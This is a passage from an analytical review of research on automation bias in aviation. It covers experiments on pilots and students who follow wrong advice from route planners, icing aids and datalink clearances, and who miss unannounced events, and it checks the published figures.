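The next W/PANES experiment tested three possible remedies. It had 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false directives.

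On average, the students made 1.85 omission errors (31 per cent) and 3.25 commission errors (54 per cent) out of a possible six of each. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a benefit if pairs had missed one fewer event on average, but it might not have been large enough to detect a smaller one.

Skitka had reason to expect that a second person might not help. In earlier research on *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups as alone. The division of work may also have mattered, because the co-pilot was doing arithmetic and could not press a button. A pair benefited only if the co-pilot looked up in time and spoke.

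Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, and this made no difference either. The word appeared beside both correct and false directives, so it did not help students tell which ones were worth checking.

The third remedy was training. Students in one group learned that they could check directives against the gauges and map, and those in a second group learned that they had to. A third group received the same order to check and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 false directives on average, compared with 3.84 in the first and 3.31 in the second. Ordering students to check did not reliably improve their performance by itself, but adding an explanation of the errors did. The third group still followed 43 per cent of the false directives.

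The training did not reduce omission errors. A directive shows a person when to check, but an unannounced event gives no signal, so avoiding omissions requires scanning the instruments constantly. According to a 1998 conference abstract, the training did reduce omission errors, but the full report and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article on the experiment, contradict this.

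This experiment can show whether a second person, a prompt or training changed the number of errors, but not how many of the errors the aid caused, because all 144 students had the aid.

### The pilots' percentages and the students' percentages

The results of the student and pilot experiments are easy to confuse because the experiments shared several authors and used the same terms. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites the 1999 W/PANES article for omission errors of 55 per cent and commission errors "approaching 100%", but those are the airline pilots' results from 1998. The students' rates were 41 per cent for omission errors and 65 per cent for commission errors.

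Qadir and Mumtaz also write that people with an imperfect aid performed worse than people without one. In W/PANES, the aided students did worse on the events where the aid failed but better over the whole task.

The mix-up matters because only the 1999 article included a group that worked without automation. A reader who subtracted the students' 3 per cent from the pilots' 55 per cent would get an excess of 52 points that nobody measured. The pilots' real excess is unknown. If a hypothetical 30 per cent of the same events would have been missed by pilots without automation, the excess would be only 25 points.

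### What students can show about professionals

The W/PANES comparison is good evidence that an aid can cause omission errors, because the experimenters decided who had the aid and gave both groups the same events. It also shows that people can make these errors even when they know the aid is fallible and the other instruments are not. Professionals could well be affected in the same way, and the pilots' errors in 1998 are consistent with that.

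The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to pilots. The students had two five-minute practice sessions and nothing at stake beyond course credit. They met an event about every 40 seconds, and the aid failed about every five and a half minutes. Pilots have years of training and far more at stake, which should make them check more. But their equipment rarely fails, so they have much less reason to expect an error. These differences work in opposite directions, so the students' 38 points are neither an upper nor a lower limit for pilots.

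Professional experience has no consistent effect. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 experiment were more prone to omission errors. Experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong advice in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 of them read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

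Error rates can differ between groups doing the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, while cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Measuring how many errors automation adds for pilots therefore requires comparing pilots who have it with pilots who don't. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) made this comparison for AI support in choosing a diversion airport.

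## How often do pilots accept wrong advice about icing, routes and diversions?

A warning reports a problem and leaves the crew to decide what to do. Route planners and some icing aids also recommend a response, so a pilot who trusts them can skip both the diagnosis and the decision. The main experiments on these aids gave some pilots no recommendation, so their results show how often pilots err unaided. The NASA experiment with the false fire message lacked that comparison.

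Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots replan flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. One screen showed a weather map, and the other showed the fuel, arrival time and turbulence for each route they considered. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. Every pilot worked through the same four cases while the researchers recorded what the pilots said.

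### A route between two thunderstorms

In the simplest version, pilots sketched their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer calculated the fuel and time. In the second version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The most automated version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, before the pilot asked for one.

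The researchers chose the third case because the software's suggestion was poor. The flight had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms lay across the route. Some reached 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. With its strictest limits (no turbulence, no rain), the software proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. It treated the weather forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas are known to be changeable, and these two could have merged. A western route was better, although it involved some turbulence.

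| Version of the software | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

For the automatic version, the conditional error probability is therefore 0.40 and the excess error rate is 0.30. Both are rough, since four errors among ten pilots are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 per cent. Five pilots in the sketching and automatic groups chose the eastern route, and four of them were in the automatic group. If the software had made no difference, chance would still have put at least four of the five in the automatic group about 15 per cent of the time. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe a fourfold increase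 in the number of pilots who accepted a poor route, from one pilot to four.

Among pilots who could ask the computer for a route, three in ten chose the poor eastern one. The computer suggested that route only to pilots who asked for a suggestion and set strict limits. If they allowed light turbulence and rain, it suggested the western route. The share choosing the poor route may therefore be higher among pilots who received the poor suggestion.

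### The pilots who checked and still chose badly

Automation bias can occur even when pilots check alternatives. As the table shows, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, but four still chose the poor route.

Their comments help to explain this. Several noted the suggested eastern route, created a western one for comparison, and then checked the turbulence forecast, which predicted moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route. They rejected the western route for this reason alone, saw no other alternative and went back to the eastern one. In effect they examined the eastern route less strictly, because they did not ask what would happen on it if the forecast was wrong.

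One pilot with the sketching tool reached the same poor route without any suggestion. He chose navigation points one at a time, avoiding the nearest storm each time, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. In the debriefing, he and one of the pilots who had accepted the automatic suggestion both said that the western route was clearly preferable. The airline pilots in the 1998 fire experiment also endorsed a rule after the flight that they had just broken.

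Layton and colleagues regard "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation, and their first case supports them. The computer suggested a route close to the northern edge of a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion chose that route, compared with two of the ten who had to sketch their own. Six of the ten sketchers stayed further north. They had to enlarge the map to choose the next leg, which made it obvious how close the computer's shorter route came to the forecast storm. Most of the pilots who could get a suggestion looked only at the national map, on which the route seemed fine. All the routes were acceptable, so nobody made an error, but the software changed what the pilots looked at before they decided. Telling them to trust the computer less would not necessarily lead them to enlarge the map.

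Suggestions also prevented poor choices. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel than going north. Three sketchers had never displayed the winds. Only one of the pilots who could request a suggestion went south, and none of those who received one automatically did. The automatic version therefore removed four inefficient choices in this case and was associated with three more poor ones in another. The poor choices in the other case were more serious, because being caught between two severe thunderstorms is much worse than flying for eight extra minutes.

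The researchers later gave the same task to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) concluded from the combined pilot and dispatcher results that an early recommendation can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they compare their options. In the common design where a computer proposes and a human makes the final decision, a proposal that arrives before the human has assessed the problem may therefore influence that assessment.

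### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Pilots usually have minutes to consider a route change, but they may have only seconds to respond to icing on approach to landing. The right response depends on where the ice is.

Ice can make a wing stall, which happens when the airflow separates from its surface and the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose and adding power. The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, normally keeps the nose up by pushing the tail down. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops without the pilot commanding it, according to Deters, Dimock and Selig. The pilot must then pull back on the controls and usually retract the flaps, because extended flaps require the tailplane to push down harder. Lowering the nose, as in a wing stall, makes a tailplane stall worse.

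Pilots often have little evidence about which surface has ice on it. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report a survey in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for ice, although they could not see some surfaces, including the tail, from the cockpit. The survey also found gaps and misconceptions in pilots' knowledge of icing. Bragg and colleagues were developing a system that would instead detect ice from its effects on how the aircraft flew. However, they found that long waves of rising and sinking air can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice does, so this method can also go wrong.

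Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested what happens when such an aid gives wrong information. Of their 27 commercial pilots, nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that recommended the response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, pilots could still notice the symptoms that the simulator reproduced, such as shaking of the airframe or the controls.

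The researchers recorded stalls and early buffets, a buffet being the shaking that disturbed airflow causes. The figures for accurate and inaccurate advice combine the two displays:

| Condition | Early buffet | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20.56% | 30.00% |
| Aid, accurate advice | 7.87% | 18.08% |
| Aid, inaccurate advice | 73.61% | 88.89% |

Pilots stalled less often than pilots with no aid when the advice was accurate, but almost three times as often when it was inaccurate. The difference of 59 percentage points is much larger than the excess in the route-planning study, though the two studies used different measures.

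### How many approaches are behind the percentages?

The percentages allow an estimate of how often each pilot received wrong advice. The smallest number of approaches that gives both 73.61 and 88.89 per cent is 72, with 53 early buffets and 64 stalls, or four for each of the 18 pilots who had an aid. If the aid was also wrong on two of the four approaches without ice, it was right on 14 of the 20, which matches the stated 70 per cent.

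The same arithmetic suggests that the comparison group's figures may include approaches without ice. The figures fit 37 early buffets and 54 stalls in 180 approaches, which is every approach that nine pilots flew, but they do not fit the 144 approaches with ice. If they include the ice-free approaches and nobody stalled on those, the unaided pilots stalled on 54 of 144 icy approaches, or 37.5 per cent. The harm from wrong advice would still be large, but the excess in stalls would be about 51 percentage points instead of 59.

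The doubt matters more for whether the aid was worth having. Using the published stall rates, the aid breaks even with no aid when its reliability *r* satisfies

18.08*r* + 88.89(1 − *r*) = 30.00,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.83. An aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would then cause more stalls than it prevented. With an unaided rate of 37.5 per cent, however, the break-even point falls to about 0.73. On the reconstructed counts the aid was right on 75 per cent of the icy approaches, so it would have made almost no difference overall. In both calculations an aid that is usually right can still leave pilots no safer, because one piece of wrong advice does so much more harm than one piece of right advice does good.

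### Why a stall is not a commission error

The 88.89 per cent is a stall rate and does not measure how many pilots followed the wrong advice. A pilot may reject the advice but lose time in doing so, and stall because the right response comes too late. Another may begin the wrong response, feel the aircraft get worse, reverse it and recover, which is a commission error without a stall. Unaided pilots also stalled, and they had no advice to follow.

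A rough estimate of the share who followed the advice is possible with two assumptions: that everyone who followed it stalled, and that everyone who ignored it stalled as often as the unaided pilots did. If *f* is the share who followed it, then

*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.30 = 0.889,

and *f* is about 0.84. The true share would be higher if some pilots followed the advice and recovered, and lower if rejecting it cost others valuable time. The result depends entirely on the assumptions, so it cannot replace a record of what each pilot did with the controls.

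Following the advice was sometimes reasonable. Pilots had to detect that it was wrong mostly by feel, under time pressure, and in a condition that some of them did not know well. A pilot who could not tell wing ice from tailplane ice would do better by following an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time than by guessing. But the pilots without an aid avoided a stall on most approaches, so many of them must have been able to use the other cues, and presumably some of the pilots with an aid could have too.

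### Status displays or command displays?

Wrong advice did the most harm with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggested that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a pilot who reads that there is ice on the wing still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it would with wing ice. A pilot who is told to lower the nose does not need that step, and so loses that chance to notice. Checklists that keep track of their own items raise a similar concern. A status display does not prevent the error, however, because a pilot who believes a wrong report about the ice can reason logically to the wrong response.

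A year later, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, reached a more qualified conclusion. They thought command displays might suit problems such as a stall, where the pilot must act immediately even at the risk of sometimes acting wrongly. Status displays might be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Icing on approach fits both descriptions, because the pilot has little time and the wrong response to a tailplane stall close to the ground could be fatal.

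### Displaying how confident the aid is

An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time on average might be right 95 per cent of the time in some conditions and 45 per cent in others. A pilot who knows only the average cannot tell whether to believe the aid now. Knowing which conditions applied would let the pilot follow the aid when it is usually right and rely on other evidence when it is not.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this idea with an icing aid based on a neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also had a display that showed its confidence as it changed during the flight.

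The pilots with the confidence display stalled less often and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which suggests that the display helped them recover from errors as well as avoid them.

The 2001 finding that command displays did more harm than status displays appears not to have held up. McGuirl and Sarter did not find the same advantage for status displays. The two displays may still not be equally safe, but the original comparison had only nine pilots per display, so a few unusual pilots could have produced much of the difference. The finding that wrong advice makes performance worse than no advice is better supported, because the effect was very large and appeared with both displays.

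A confidence display helps only if the aid's confidence falls when the aid is wrong. The route planner in the Layton study treated the forecast as certain, so a confidence display would probably have reassured pilots even when the planner proposed a poor route.

Later work on icing has not always tested wrong advice. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection System* describes a trial of ICEPro, a NASA aid that displays warnings and safe flight limits for an aircraft with ice on it. Twenty-nine pilots flew the same approaches, some with ICEPro and some with ordinary displays. The researchers measured the pilots' performance and workload and asked for their opinions. This kind of trial can show whether the aid helps when it works, but not how often pilots would follow it when it is wrong.

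### AI advisers for diversions and routes

Newer aids use AI to advise on many of the same decisions, including where to land when the planned airport is no longer suitable. *Beyond Recommendations*, the 2024 study of diversions, used 32 professional pilots to compare AI recommendations of an airport with *continuous support*, which helps pilots follow the relevant information throughout the flight. Pilots decided faster when they had both. Continuous support also encouraged them to consider matters the system did not cover.

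The second result is directly relevant to the problem in the 1994 Layton study, where pilots with the automatic version saw the computer's route before forming their own view. A pilot who has followed the weather and the condition of possible airports from the start can compare a recommendation with a view they already hold. But measures of decision speed and ways of reasoning don't show how many pilots would accept a recommendation to fly to a badly chosen airport.

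*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people need to adjust their trust when an AI system's performance varies or its advice conflicts with other sources. The paper is about decision support in general, not the cockpit. Even in a cockpit, trust ratings would be a poor substitute for counts of pilots' decisions, because a pilot may distrust an aid but still follow it for lack of time to find an alternative, or trust it highly but reject one suggestion that looks odd.

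Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions from Flyways, an AI route adviser, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. This rate covers all the suggestions, good and bad, so the low figure doesn't show that dispatchers screened out the bad ones. They may have rejected many sound suggestions because the saving was too small to justify a change of plan. If 5 per cent of the suggestions were bad, dispatchers could have accepted all of those and still accepted only 32 per cent overall.

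## How often do pilots miss events that nothing announces?

In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled 26 simulator studies and estimated that pilots had an overall miss rate of 0.32 for *off-nominal* events, meaning rare or unexpected events outside normal operations. The NASA-funded team wanted the figures for computer models of pilots, which are cheaper than a simulator trial for every new piece of cockpit equipment.

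The 0.32 combines two problems. A pilot may miss a fault on the instrument panel because the automation failed to announce it, which is an omission error. A pilot may also miss an aircraft on the runway that no automation was supposed to announce, because a cockpit display held their attention.

### Choosing and weighting the studies

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010) describe the method in full in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*. They found more than 80 studies and kept 34, of which 26 reported miss rates. To qualify, a study had to use human pilots who had received no training for the event and no hint that it might happen. The event could happen only once per pilot or about once per condition. It also had to begin at a clear moment and call for a response that an observer could record, such as a button press or a spoken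 remark. These rules exclude faults that develop slowly and problems that pilots have to work out from conflicting clues.

In all the studies, the pilots could have seen the event if they had looked in the right place and expected it. Some events, such as an aircraft on the runway, were outside the window, and others were on the instrument panel. In a few studies, the event was an error in an instruction from air traffic control.

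The team pooled the studies because a pilot can be truly surprised only once, so most experiments produce very little data. They divided the total misses by the total events instead of averaging the studies' miss rates. In their example, pilots miss 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another. The average of the two rates is 0.40, but the pooled rate is 31/55, or 0.56, because the larger study counts for more.

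If pilots in a study met several events and the researchers did not report the first one separately, the team counted every event. The significance tests treat one pilot's repeated responses as if they came from different people, so the differences between conditions are less certain than the test results indicate.

Neither publication gives the number of events used to calculate the miss rate of 0.32, but the breakdown by location adds up to 298 misses in 938 opportunities, which rounds to 0.32.

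### Surprise and eye-catching displays

The main comparisons are these:

| Condition with more misses | Condition with fewer misses |
|---|---|
| First unexpected event a pilot met: 94 of 195 (0.48) | Later events: 181 of 625 (0.29) |
| Event on the instrument panel: 103 of 261 (0.39) | Event outside the window: 195 of 677 (0.29) |
| With a head-up display: 66 of 169 (0.39) | Without one: 202 of 655 (0.31) |
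| With a highway-in-the-sky display, outside events only: 72 of 159 (0.45) | Without one: 111 of 494 (0.22) |
| Wrong clearance sent as text only: 260 of 378 (0.69) | Text and voice: 19 of 50 (0.38), probably 23 of 50 (0.46) |

Surprise mattered mainly for events outside the window, where pilots missed half of the first events and 23 per cent of the later ones. On the instrument panel, they missed 41 per cent of both first and later events. Gore and colleagues suggest that pilots know from real flying that things go wrong in the cockpit, so the first such event in an experiment surprises them less than the first aircraft on a runway does.

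Part of the effect of surprise on outside events comes from the *highway-in-the-sky display*, which draws the planned route as a path through the air. In these studies it was on the panel below the window, and pilots met most of the first outside events while using it. The published counts make it possible to separate the two influences. Without the highway display, pilots missed 19 of 58 first events (33 per cent) and 92 of the 436 others (21 per cent). The gap is 12 percentage points, less than half of the 27 points in the unadjusted comparison. With the display the gap is 23 points. (The "others" include some events that the original studies did not sort by order.)

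The formulas are worth checking against the counts before these results are used in a model. Gore and colleagues propose calculating the chance of missing a truly surprising event by subtracting 0.12 from the chance of missing an expected one. Subtracting would make pilots less likely to miss surprising events, but the studies found the opposite. The formula should add the difference, which is 0.19 in the main comparison.

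A *head-up display* projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can read it without looking down. Yet pilots missed more events outside the window with a head-up display (36 per cent) than without one (27 per cent). The highway display also complicates this comparison, because many of the pilots without a head-up display were looking down at a highway display. On flights without a highway display, pilots missed 41 per cent of events with a head-up display and 26 per cent without one. Pilots can evidently miss events in the outside world, even with it in view, if they are attending to the symbols in front of it.

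Many of the studies, particularly those of highway displays, tested general aviation pilots flying alone. In an airliner, one pilot could look outside while the other followed the display. Hooey and colleagues recommend that airlines require this, but their data cannot show how many misses it would prevent.

The comparison between outside and cockpit events is the least consistent. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that pilots missed 55 per cent of outside events and 19 per cent of those on the panel. Elsewhere, the same team reported the opposite pattern, with 29 per cent missed outside and 39 per cent on the panel. For this paper, they pooled 35 studies and sorted them differently. Its conclusion, however, describes an advantage for events in the forward view, which contradicts its own percentages. Neither pair of figures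 reliably shows whether pilots notice more outside the cockpit or inside it.

### Wrong clearances sent as text

Datalink sends air traffic control instructions to the cockpit as text instead of by voice. Four of the pooled studies planted errors in these instructions. Some instructions were impossible, such as one to climb to an altitude below the aircraft's current one. Others were inappropriate, such as one to turn onto a taxiway where another aircraft was coming the other way.

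Pilots missed 54 per cent of impossible clearances and 85 per cent of inappropriate ones when the clearances came only as text. An impossible clearance contradicts a number the pilot can read in the cockpit, while an inappropriate one makes sense until the pilot thinks about other traffic. Gore and colleagues warn that the 85 per cent figure may be too high, because people in an experiment tend to go along with odd instructions they might question on a real flight.

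Adding voice seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. Hooey and colleagues give a miss rate of 0.38 for text with voice. The full report lists 19 misses in 50 for this condition, which is 0.38, but gives the rate beside it as 0.46. Two other tables break down the same 50 clearances, and each adds up to 23 misses, or 0.46. If that count is right, adding voice reduced the miss rate by 23 percentage points, not 31.

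The average for text with voice also combines two very different results. Pilots missed 3 of 25 errors when they had a map that showed the cleared route, but 20 of 25 when they had no map. That second rate, 80 per cent, is worse than the 66 per cent for text alone without a map. Voice cannot be a dependable safeguard if pilots who both heard and read the clearance still missed that many errors. With so few clearances in each group, the difference could also come from how the studies were run, such as how obvious the planted errors were.

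A map did not help pilots who received clearances only as text. They missed 74 per cent of the errors with a map and 66 per cent without one. For clearances given by voice alone, there are only 18 cases, all from one study, and pilots missed the error in 6 of them. The best supported of these results is that pilots usually accept a plausible but wrong clearance when it arrives as text.

Accepting a wrong clearance resembles a commission error, but the instruction comes from a controller, and the datalink only carries it. These figures apply to automation bias only if pilots treat a controller's text message as they treat a computer's advice, which the studies did not test.

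### How many of the misses were omission errors?

None of the team's publications gives counts for individual studies, so it is impossible to recalculate the miss rate for omission errors alone. The published groups still allow a rough restriction of the pool:

| Events counted | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All events sorted by location | 298 of 938 | 0.32 |
| Events outside the window | 195 of 677 | 0.29 |
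| Events on the instrument panel | 103 of 261 | 0.39 |
| Errors in clearances | 289 of 446 | 0.65 |

Nearly three quarters of the 938 events were outside the window. They included aircraft and radio towers in the flight path, and runways that were not where the display placed them. A pilot who misses a radio tower while watching a highway display has been distracted, but was usually not relying on an alert that failed to come. Excluding the outside events raises the miss rate from 0.32 to 0.39.

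The remaining group is still too broad, because it includes warning lights and severe weather alerts on the panel, which are themselves announcements. The 1998 NASA study is one experiment in the pool that clearly fits the definition of an omission error. In it, airline pilots faced three unannounced automation errors and missed about 55 per cent of them. If the team counted all three events for each of the two dozen pilots, that study supplied about 40 of the 103 misses on the panel. The other panel events would then have a miss rate of about 63 in 189, or 0.33.

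The best restricted estimate is therefore between 0.39 and 0.55, and the upper end depends on a single experiment. The 0.32 figure probably understates how often pilots miss silent automation failures.

Clearance errors would also raise the overall rate of 0.32. Hooey and colleagues write that their analyses covered both newly appearing events and errors in information, but the 0.32 cannot include all 446 clearances, because they outnumber all the panel events together and do not belong with the events outside. If the team left them all out, adding them would raise the overall rate to 587 in 1,384, or 0.42.

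The pool contains only one direct comparison with pilots who had no automated aid, and it measures response time. In two studies, pilots took an average of 7.65 seconds to respond to an event when a detection aid had failed and 5.05 seconds when they had never had an aid. Gore and colleagues use this difference to set a rule for computer models that multiplies the normal noticing time by 1.5 whenever an aid fails. The direction agrees with the student results in W/PANES, but the factor of 1.5 has almost no statistical support, because a difference at least this large would arise about 71 per cent of the time if the aid made no difference.

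Pilots also responded faster to critical events such as engine failures, taking an average of 5 seconds, than to less critical ones such as autopilot malfunctions, which took 14 seconds. Gore and colleagues call this difference statistically insignificant and report a p-value of 0.18. However, the *t* value they report, 2.69 with 14 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018, so the difference is probably real.

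### Where pilots look

People are more likely to miss a change when they do not expect it, when it is faint or when they are looking elsewhere. Psychologists call this *change blindness*. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) cite an airliner crash in the Florida Everglades in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*. The crew missed both the autopilot's unintentional disengagement and a low-altitude alert. To predict such misses, the researchers built a model of a pilot's eye movements called N-SEEV, which stands for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value.

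In the model, the pilot's eye moves between displays. It goes more often to displays that change frequently, because the pilot expects something new there, and to those that matter for an important task. It goes less often to distant displays, because long eye movements take effort. A bright or sudden change attracts the eye by itself. The researchers place an event somewhere in the cockpit or outside it and run the simulation 1,000 times to see how long the eye takes to reach it. The simulated pilot looks at two places per second, and the model counts a miss if the eye has not reached the event within 7.5 seconds.

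A much simpler calculation gives an idea of why misses are common. In 7.5 seconds the pilot looks at 15 places. Suppose that each look has a 5 per cent chance of landing on the display with the fault, whatever came before, and that the fault does nothing to attract the eye. The chance that all 15 looks go elsewhere is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

If the display gets 10 per cent of the looks, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 0.21. A pilot who sensibly gives most attention to the instruments needed to fly the aircraft can still miss a fault on a rarely used display almost half the time. A warning sound or a flashing light makes detection depend less on the scan, because it attracts attention wherever the pilot is looking.

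The full model reproduced the pooled results moderately well. Its predictions for six conditions were all within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rates, with a correlation of 0.73. However, six conditions are few, and the team had no firm reason for the 7.5-second limit except that it fit the data. They also acknowledge choosing comparisons in which the pooled studies showed large effects. The model underestimated the effect of surprise, possibly because many of the first events in the pool happened with a highway display. The model is better evidence for the kind of mechanism than for any particular miss rate.

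### Looking at a reading without noticing it

The model counts an event as noticed as soon as the pilot looks at it. An experiment in a Boeing 747-400 simulator showed that airline pilots sometimes look at an event without noticing it.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tested ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device recorded where they looked. An experimenter took the place of the second pilot. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

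The researchers were especially interested in the *flight mode annunciator*, a row of short labels on the main flight display that shows what the autopilot and automatic throttle are doing. Pilots select many modes on a separate panel, but the automation can also change modes by itself. The researchers made the annunciator show an artificial change three times during the flight, twice in the label for climb and descent and once in the label for the throttle. Near the end, the *glideslope* indication, which shows whether the aircraft is on the correct descent path to the runway, disappeared.

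These events test different things. An artificial label is wrong information, which the pilot can catch only by knowing which mode should be active. The glideslope failure is closer to an omission test, because no message points it out and the pilot has to notice that a symbol is missing. An automatic mode change is a borderline case, because the annunciator displays it, but only as a small label change that a pilot can easily overlook without a sound or warning light.

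The results, published in 2007, confirmed that pilots monitored basic flight information far more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes. Looking at the labels more often would not have solved the whole problem, because this experiment and others showed that looking directly at an indication does not guarantee that the pilot is aware of it or understands it (Mumaw and Billman, *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*).

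To notice a wrong reading, a pilot must look at it, take in what it shows, recall or work out what it should show, and compare the two. Eye tracking records only the first step. The labels "VNAV PTH" and "VNAV ALT", for example, stand for two modes of vertical navigation. Both are normal, so neither looks wrong by itself. A pilot who has no clear expectation about which should be active can read the label correctly and still not notice that the wrong mode is active. Similarly, the setting of "–33" before the Strasbourg crash looked plausible unless someone compared it with the active mode.

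A pilot who has just selected a mode also expects to see its label, and a quick glance may confirm little more than that some label is in the usual place. This resembles the false memories of fire signs in the 1998 experiment. In both cases the pilots had the information in front of them and did not use it, but the 747-400 experiment does not show that the same process caused both.

Before the results were in, Mumaw asked whether pilots miss changes because they scan badly or because they do not know the automation well enough to know what to expect. Boeing's earlier work suggested that a lack of knowledge was at least part of the cause. Airlines mostly taught pilots how to operate the automation and much less about why a mode exists or when to use it. Many pilots learned a limited set of procedures without a general understanding of the system. Telling them to look at the annunciator more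 often would help little if they did not know what it should display.

Eye tracking can also underestimate what a pilot knows. Mumaw and Billman note that an operator may be aware of information without looking directly at it. For example, a pilot could see movement in peripheral vision or hear the other pilot call out a change. Eye tracking is therefore good evidence of how pilots distribute their attention, but a poor substitute for counting the faults pilots report or correct.

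### How well do crews monitor together?

The 747-400 experiment tested one pilot at a time. Earlier research on monitoring had also concentrated on individuals acting as the flying pilot, and very few studies had looked at the other pilot, whose duties explicitly include monitoring. Jarvis (2017) therefore collected eye-tracking data from Boeing 737 crews for *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*.

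Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the FAA, concludes that data on how, and how well, pilots monitor are still limited. Monitoring, as defined in the report, includes both looking at the instruments and comparing what they show with the values and modes the pilot expects. Existing guidance mostly describes what pilots should achieve, with less detail on how to achieve it.

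Sarter also quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's view in 1994 that inadequate monitoring caused more than 80 per cent of accidents. This figure doesn't measure how often pilots miss events, because it counts only accidents. If pilots caught 999 out of 1,000 silent faults and the one they missed caused the only accident, inadequate monitoring would have caused 100 per cent of accidents even though pilots missed only 0.1 per cent of the faults.

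### Traffic alerts that miss conflicts

An unreliable alert can also change how pilots divide their attention before anything goes wrong. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots on a simplified computer task in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). The students used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An automated alert was wrong about a quarter of the time, and the students knew it could miss conflicts or give false alarms.

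In the first experiment, with 12 students, the basic alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second, with 12 other students, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe expected the additional false alarms to make students respond more slowly and the fewer misses to let them concentrate on the joystick task. Students in the second experiment did control the cursor better, but they responded more slowly only in some conditions, such as when the joystick task was easy. They also became much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic.

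The researchers measured accuracy with *d′* ("d-prime") and did not publish miss rates. A *d′* of zero means a person is guessing, and a higher score means they separate real conflicts from harmless traffic more reliably. The students scored 1.89 in the first experiment and 3.38 in the second, which correspond to about 83 and 95 per cent correct for a person with no bias towards either answer. The alert alone was right about 75 per cent of the time, so the students must have corrected many of its errors.

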